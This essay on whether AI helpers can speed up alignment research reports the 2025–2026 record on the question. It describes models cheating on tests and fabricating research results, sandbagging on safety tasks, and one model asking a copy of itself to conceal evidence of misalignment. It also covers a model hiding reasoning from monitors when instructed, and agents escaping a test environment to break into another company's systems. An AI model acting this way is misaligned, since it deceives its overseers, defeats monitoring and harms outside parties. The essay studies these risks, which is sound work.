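Readers disputed this. One pointed out that developers have improved AI most at software engineering, one of the last skills a worried person would want it to have, because it helps AI build its successors. The same reader argued that developers can raise one skill only slightly above a model's general level, and that models are still bad at conceptual research. Separate experiments led by Chen and Kirgis suggest that both sides have a point. AI helpers did well on ten scored faults but badly on two unscored research questions.

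Christiano's forecasts may also need revising. One reader reported that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow transition by his own definition, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

A different objection is harder to answer from the record of the past four years. Danger might stay near zero while ability rises steadily, then climb fast once ability passes some threshold. Developers might have a model that seems fine and that they understand fairly well, and the next might be only slightly better but able to fool the tests and escape. Nobody would have seen a jump in ability beforehand, so both men would expect the steady progress seen so far.

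Even so, it is now hard to defend the claim that an AI must be catastrophically dangerous before it can help with alignment at all. AI systems have reduced known faults in other models, and there is no sign that they could have taken over the world. But Yudkowsky's claim was about help large enough to end the danger, which no AI has yet given.

His side can also point out that dangerous abilities can arrive before useful ones. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cybersecurity ability the company calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is far short of being able to take over the world, but it came before anyone had shown that an AI could do alignment research as well as the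 best people.

### Four reasons for a bad result

Imagine that a developer asks a helper to write a test for whether the next model lies to its users. The next model does lie, but it passes. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The helper was scheming, and designed the test so that a dishonest successor would get through.
- It was reward hacking, and wrote whatever its reviewers would score highly.
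- It was *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing less well than it could.
- It did its best and made a mistake that nobody noticed.

Reward hacking, an honest mistake and scheming can all leave the developer with the same useless test, but the remedies differ. A better way of scoring tests would reduce reward hacking, and a reviewer with different blind spots might catch an honest mistake. A scheming helper that knew about both precautions could plan around them.

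Some people argue that using AI to solve alignment is circular, because an AI's answer is useful only if the AI aims at the right answer. This argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, since an AI with perfect goals can still be wrong. It only partly covers reward hacking. There the AI does aim at the wrong thing, a score, but people chose that score and can improve it for one task without a general theory of alignment.

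Scheming fits the circular argument best. If a helper has a hidden aim and undermines the research that would expose it, people can't remove the aim without knowledge they hoped to get from the helper. Sandbagging to serve a hidden aim has the same result. The argument is therefore strongest if capable helpers are likely to scheme and people can't catch them. If helpers mostly cheat and blunder, people have the ordinary problem of getting good work from an unreliable source, which can be serious but isn't circular.

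Carlsmith points out that scheming would also make progress in checking AI's work in other sciences less likely to carry over to alignment, since a scheming AI could do honest work in chemistry and sabotage only alignment research. Sandbagging poses a different problem, because reliably telling good research from bad doesn't help if the AI withholds the good research.

### Cheating that people noticed

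METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried in June 2026 to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. For Sol, the estimate depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method.

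| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Reward hacking makes a model's ability hard to measure, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use only helpers below a dangerous level of ability. METR had to rely on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

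Sol's cheating extended to research. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged instances of "fabricating research results" in its system card for GPT-5.6, the company's published report on how the model performed in testing. An AI that fabricates results fails at alignment research itself, and in a long project the fabrication could go unnoticed until somebody tried to repeat the experiment.

METR was still partly reassured, because the faults were fairly obvious and OpenAI had found and reported them. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR thought it helped that OpenAI had not trained against the model's *chain of thought*, the notes that a model writes as it works through a problem. Penalising bad intentions in those notes could teach a model to stop writing them down.

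METR wrote that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. It had some grounds for this concern, since the incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts by the earlier model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thought that outside testers could not determine before a model's release whether it had learned to avoid detection, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

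METR's independence had limits. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR said that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Fewer visible faults

Less than three months later, OpenAI released Astra, a model with fewer visible faults. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

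The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and on how often the monitor notices. Suppose the older model misbehaves seriously in 2% of tasks and the monitor catches 90% of these cases. It then flags 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% of tasks. If the figure for the new model is 0.9%, it may misbehave half as often:

0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9%.

Or it may misbehave just as often while the monitor catches half as much:

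0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9%.

OpenAI's other results make the second explanation hard to rule out. The company found that Astra controlled its chain of thought better than Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes succeeded at certain sabotage tasks too. Astra also depends less on written notes. According to Transformer, the AI Security Institute found that it could solve mathematical problems without writing down any reasoning, including some that would take a human expert about half an hour.

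But these experiments tested what Astra can do when asked to evade monitoring, and provide little evidence about whether it does so unasked. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and suggested that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring about an elaborate plot carried out over several days, but less so about research, where one small decision, such as which results to leave out, can change a study's conclusion.

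Astra is also much more likely than Sol to mention in its notes that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, therefore concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour did not "provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Leike had thought that awareness of tests contributed only slightly to the improvement in Anthropic's models during 2025, but he was judging different models, so both conclusions could be right.

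In one OpenAI test that tempted models to cheat on hard problems, Astra cheated 0.0% of the time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had helped investigate an earlier incident with OpenAI's agents, did not find this encouraging. When particular faults drop from a high rate to almost nothing between two models, he suspects that the developer has suppressed each fault without fixing the cause. Fixing the cause would also produce a rate of zero, so the result is consistent with his suspicion but doesn't confirm it. Tests in situations that the developer hadn't specifically prepared the model for would be more informative.

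The AI Security Institute ran one such test by simulating the conditions behind a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents acted outside their authorisation. In the best known incident, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI research executive, as saying that the company had taken particular care to teach GPT-6 Astra to stay within what the user intended. In the simulation, Astra still took harmful actions well outside its task, in some cases despite explicit instructions that should have ruled them out.

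Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so it might have behaved better in the real world. The Institute was wary of this excuse because, in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before they acted.

The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* says that a model misbehaving less often while getting better at hiding things is "exactly the scary combination". The combination is certainly bad for the people who have to decide whether to trust the model, because it weakens the favourable evidence. However, it is not much evidence that Astra is scheming, since a well-aligned model that had become more capable would look much the same. It too would be better at concealment when researchers asked for it.

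### Sabotage of safety research

Few results directly show whether models deliberately do worse work on safety. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was "sandbagging/self-sabotaging on safety related tasks it doesn't like". He is well placed to notice, but this is one researcher's impression, not a measurement. OpenAI's system card says the company would probably be unable to catch the model if it tried to sandbag covertly, so the absence of a confirmed case is not very reassuring.

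Researchers could test whether a model is holding back on safety work by giving it pairs of tasks that need the same skills, such as finding a mistake in a program that detects lying and finding a similar mistake in a program that sorts photographs. If the model did consistently worse on the safety tasks, researchers would need to explain the gap, even if nothing in its notes looked suspicious. A model that recognised the comparison could hide the gap by doing equally badly on both tasks.

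*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment, though one further from real research. The team trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only what the training text said about AI. They gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. Bootstrapping depends on every helper choosing the developers' goals when it designs the next one.

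| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices | On questions with no matching training text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories made up only about 1% of the training data. Their effect weakened but didn't disappear after the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the models trained on the additional good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary models.

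This result supports using AI helpers before the theory is finished, because it suggests that developers can easily change a model's tendencies without a theory of why its goals would stay stable. But the models were small and only had to pick between two written answers, and a capable scheming model would pick the aligned answer too. The experiment measures what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what a more powerful agent does halfway through a real project.

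### Useful and unreliable at the same time

Today's models are a problem for the strongest claims on both sides. They do a lot of useful research, which shouldn't be possible if every useful system were already catastrophic. They also fabricate results and exceed their authority, which makes it hard to call them safe enough for the job in general.

Whether a system can be trusted to help may depend on the job. A tendency to cheat hardly matters if a trusted program checks the helper's proofs. But a helper that edits its successor's training code or monitoring software could do lasting harm, and the incidents of 2026 are good reason to supervise it. Much of the most valuable alignment work needs this kind of access, so restricting a helper's access also makes it less useful.

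METR wrote in its report on Sol that current models' lack of ability, more than their alignment, limits the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. Christiano was right that this leaves room for useful work. But the protection weakens as helpers become more capable, so developers would need to replace it with better evidence about the models' aims. Astra's less revealing notes have made one of developers' main sources of evidence worse.

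Developers could also try to stop at a level where AI helpers are useful but still too limited to endanger people. One contributor to the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thought the real difficulty for bootstrapping was stopping at a system that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more competent than people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at Astra's launch that the company would "withhold scaling" if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level. He gave no figure for that level, and Transformer questioned what it could be if Astra had not already reached it.

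## Which order is faster, and whether developers would keep to it

The two sides' third major disagreement is about time. An AI that can write code, run experiments and find mistakes can use those skills to study alignment or to build a more powerful AI. People who want AI's help early hope it will finish alignment research before dangerous AI arrives, while people who want to settle the theory first worry that the same help will bring dangerous AI even sooner.

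### A race between two kinds of research

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose humans working alone would take 20 years to solve alignment and 8 years to build dangerous AI. AI helpers arrive after 4 years, when 16 years of alignment work and 4 years of *capabilities* work (research that makes AI more powerful) remain at human speed. From then on, the helpers multiply the speed of alignment research by *a* and that of capabilities research by *c*.

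The remaining alignment work takes 16/a years and the remaining capabilities work takes 4/c years. Alignment finishes first only if

16/a < 4/c, which means a/c > 4.

| What the helpers speed up | a | c | Alignment finishes | Dangerous AI arrives | Alignment work done by then, in years at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | Year 20 | Year 8 | 8 |
| Capabilities only | 1 | 2 | Year 20 | Year 6 | 6 |
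| Both equally | 2 | 2 | Year 12 | Year 6 | 8 |
| Alignment more than capabilities | 5 | 2 | Year 7.2 | Year 6 | 14 |
| Alignment only | 5 | 1 | Year 7.2 | Year 8 | All 20 |

When a is 5 and c is 2, researchers finish alignment almost 13 years earlier than they would have without helpers, but still more than a year too late. They do complete 14 years' worth of work before the danger arrives, instead of 8. The extra work might help a lot if alignment consists of many separate repairs and checks, but very little if it depends on one theory that nobody has finished.

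The worst case in the table is when developers use AI for capabilities research but not for alignment. Someone who distrusts AI's help with alignment therefore can't improve matters just by refusing it while everyone else keeps using AI for capabilities. Theory first makes sense in this model only if capabilities research also slows down.

A halt changes the result completely. If developers stop capabilities research when the helpers arrive and never resume, alignment finishes first at any speed. If they stop for h years and then resume at speed c, alignment finishes first when

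16/a < h + 4/c.

With a = 5 and c = 2, a halt of just over 1.2 years is enough. If people do all the alignment research themselves, so that a = 1, the halt has to last more than 14 years. Supporters of a halt therefore have a reason to want AI's help too, provided they can trust the results.

The timing of the help also matters. If the same helpers arrived after 2 years, a/c would only have to exceed 18/6 = 3, but if they arrived after 6 years, it would have to exceed 14/2 = 7. This favours starting early, although the first helpers will probably be too weak to multiply anything by 5.

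The model leaves out a lot. It treats alignment as a fixed amount of work, and it counts only research that turns out to be right. If helpers produce five times as many results but half of them are wrong, a is 2.5 at best. The model also keeps c constant, but faster capabilities research should produce better helpers, which would speed up capabilities research again.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

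OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of their own research in September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges developers.

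These figures measure effort rather than progress. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI also warned that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't rise as fast as its figures for agents.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development its models do. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work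 was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages.

A share of the work is not a speed either. If AI takes over the quick tasks, the slow ones still determine when a project finishes. Engineers call this *Amdahl's law*. Suppose coding takes up 80% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project becomes

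1 / (0.20 + 0.80/10) ≈ 3.6

times faster, and even instant coding could only make it five times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As Claude wrote more of the code, people's reviews of it became the bottleneck.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster overall, but probably not yet twice as fast. In September it still found no sustained doubling in speed.

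An outside investigation soon produced a higher figure. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR published the results in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Improvement was measured with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

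METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The pace rose by 0.9 of its old value, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which is a very rough estimate of c. With that value, the model's alignment researchers would need a to be above 6.8.

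METR's figure is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

Readers can't check much of METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. This is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders have to take METR's word for one of its most important findings, that it saw no significant bottleneck to further progress.

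### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Research can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out when research would keep accelerating. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute.

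They multiply three quantities, each of which measures how strongly one thing responds to another:

- How much algorithms improve when research effort grows. They estimate this at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- How much AI capabilities rise when algorithms improve. They estimate this at about 6.5, measuring capabilities with the Epoch index.
- How much research effort rises with each extra point on that index. They have almost no direct evidence about this one, so call it r.

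The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

1 × 6.5 × r > 1, so r > 0.15.

In other words, each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. The models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain and possibly zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. That is well below 15%, and they think the fourfold figure is too high. But they think the return has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

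By the time of METR's investigation, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. If the doubling came from a model fewer than five points better, each point would have raised productivity by more than 15%. People often misjudge their own productivity, though, and staff time is only one input to research.

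*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the same question in terms of a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. The two cases can look much alike at first. For example, an improvement of 1 unit leads to 0.73 units after three cycles if the number is 0.9, and to 1.33 if it is 1.1. AI development could therefore become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, so a developer who waits for visible acceleration before slowing down may wait too long.

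### Whether alignment research speeds up as much

Nobody has published a comparable measurement of a, the speed-up in alignment research. Leike's informal poll at Anthropic gives a rough idea. Alignment managers who would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools presumably think the remaining 75–90% can do as much with AI as the whole team could without it. That implies a speed-up of between 1/0.90 ≈ 1.1 and 1/0.75 ≈ 1.3. The poll predates the faster progress of 2026, so the speed-up is probably higher now.

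Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, argues that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research. A developer can usually tell within days whether a change has made a model faster or better at a benchmark, and an AI can try thousands of changes. Much of alignment research has no benchmark that can settle whether an idea is right.

Cunningham and colleagues partly support this. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a model run more efficiently, and less with work that is hard to check, such as designing a new architecture. But designing an architecture is capabilities research, so the difficulty is not limited to alignment. The alignment work in which AI helpers reduced ten known faults was also easy to check. Dai's argument is therefore strongest for the conceptual questions in alignment, and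 much weaker for reducing faults that people can already measure.

A shortage of chips could favour alignment. Capabilities researchers often have to run large experiments, and extra AI labour doesn't help while they wait for computing power. Suppose waiting for chips takes up half of the time in capabilities research and a tenth of the time in alignment research, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. Then

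c = 1 / (0.50 + 0.50/10) ≈ 1.8 and a = 1 / (0.10 + 0.90/10) ≈ 5.3,

which makes a/c about 2.9. Now suppose another 30% of alignment research is judgement that AI can't speed up. In that case a falls to 1 / (0.40 + 0.60/10) ≈ 2.2, and a/c is only about 1.2. Most of alignment's advantage has gone.

METR did not find significant bottlenecks, which is some evidence against relying on a shortage of chips. The AI agents' poor results on research questions without a score suggest that judgement is a constraint. It seems more likely that AI is speeding up capabilities research at least as much as it is speeding up the hardest parts of alignment, though a direct measurement could easily change this conclusion.

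### How companies divide the work

The two speeds also depend on how much AI labour a company gives to each kind of research. Most of the human researchers at AI companies work on capabilities, and a sceptic can reasonably ask why companies would assign human-level AI differently. A company whose rivals are only a few months behind will have the same reason to stay ahead as it has now.

Suppose a company has 10 people working on alignment and 90 on capabilities, and gains 1,000 AI researchers who are as good as the human ones. If it divides them in the same proportion, both groups become 11 times as large. Assuming that speed depends only on the number of researchers, a/c is 1, and the company reaches dangerous AI sooner but with the same amount of alignment work done as it would have had without the AI researchers.

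To raise a/c above 4, the company would have to assign about 330 of the 1,000 AI researchers to alignment. If they were half as useful in alignment as in capabilities research, it would need just over 500. In either case, the 16 years of remaining alignment work would take less than eight months, which would leave people very little time to notice mistakes.

A constant share might still be enough if alignment needs much less work than in the model. Companies might also change their priorities as the danger becomes more obvious, since putting capabilities first is easier to justify when AI systems can't do much harm.

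Anthropic reported that in one week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power used for the AI-driven part of that research. Anthropic may therefore direct a larger share of its AI labour than of its other resources to safety. But the figures cover only one week, and as Anthropic pointed out, safety research can take a lot of people's time without using much computing power. Reports also differ on what the figures measure. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes them as computing power for safety monitoring, which is a narrower category.

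People also have to spend some effort overseeing the AI helpers. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Automated monitors checked all their actions and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reached a person. This arrangement may be sensible, but it relies heavily on automated review to pick out the transcripts that most need human attention.

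In November, Anthropic also moved some of its staff. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already left capabilities work for safety, alignment and monitoring teams, and more than 100 other employees were following them. These moves are better evidence than a promise, and they count against the claim that companies will never change their priorities, but they don't show how far companies would go if a rival were about to overtake them.

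### What happened when OpenAI paused

A partial pause can leave the overall pace almost unchanged, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Some other research continued under stricter controls.

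On August 7, OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply the total dropped by only about 2%.

OpenAI reasonably concluded that a developer that restricts one use of its computing power will put that power to other uses. Pausing the most dangerous model may still be worthwhile, because that model poses the immediate risk. But to gain time for alignment, a rule would also have to cover what the developer does with the spare chips. For instance, it could require the developer to use them for safety research, which would raise *a* while holding down *c*.

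### What has to come before the next step

Theory first and help first are both views about order. Developers and governments can turn such views into rules that require something to happen before a developer may go on.

Developers' promises have not reliably predicted what they do. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Nine months later, without any pledge requiring it to, the company put off pretraining its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its basic abilities.

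*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei explained the pause. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the one in place at the time. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller experiments continued, and Anthropic promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

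Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. The rule applies directly to bootstrapping, but as UNN describes it, the wait covers only work that expands the capabilities of future models, so Anthropic could apparently use the new model for alignment research in the meantime. Under the speed model, this is the right kind of restriction.

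Its effect is probably small, however. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 45 days and can make no progress on the next one until the wait is over. A 14-day wait would stretch each cycle to 59 days, and a 90-day wait to 135. The real effect would be smaller, because the previous model could keep working. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter wait to competition and investor pressure.

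Other proposals would bind every developer. In September, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Pachocki, called that month for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Amodei's November proposals for federal law would make companies assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous.

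| Rule | What has to come first | What may then go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | A solution to alignment | Development of more powerful AI |
| OpenAI's proposal | A safety case | A frontier training run |
| Amodei's proposed law | A risk assessment | Training, internal use or release |
| Anthropic's delay | Alignment and security that satisfy Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | Use of a new model to build more capable ones |

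Only MIRI's rule requires anything like a finished theory. The others let a developer continue on weaker evidence, and Anthropic's 14-day waiting period requires no evidence, although the developer might learn something during it.

Rules that apply before training or internal use have an important advantage over rules that apply only before release, because they also cover unreleased models. The acceleration that METR measured came from unreleased models, so a rule about release would not have stopped them from helping to build their successors.

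What triggers a rule also matters. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against that policy. When a developer sets the threshold, holds the data and decides whether the threshold has been crossed, outsiders need access like METR's to know whether the rule is working.

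### How long a slowdown would need to be

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is short compared with the alignment work that may remain. If helpers make alignment research five times as fast, researchers can do 30 weeks' worth of work at human speed in that time, less than 4% of the 16 years remaining in the speed model.

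In a passage quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic's CEO calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up safety research. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that people are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of many years would therefore need an international agreement.

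Even the favourable case in the speed model, with a = 5 and c = 2, requires a halt of more than 14 months, which is longer than that lead. The numbers are invented, so this doesn't settle who is right, but it does show that a plan relying on a national lead works only if the remaining alignment work is small or AI speeds it up enormously.

In June, Anthropic called for a global mechanism, verifiable by countries, to slow or pause frontier development. Such an agreement would be hard to reach. Ghaffary reports that after Amodei's September essay, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, so he did not support even domestic limits.

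Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, Lifland would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing.
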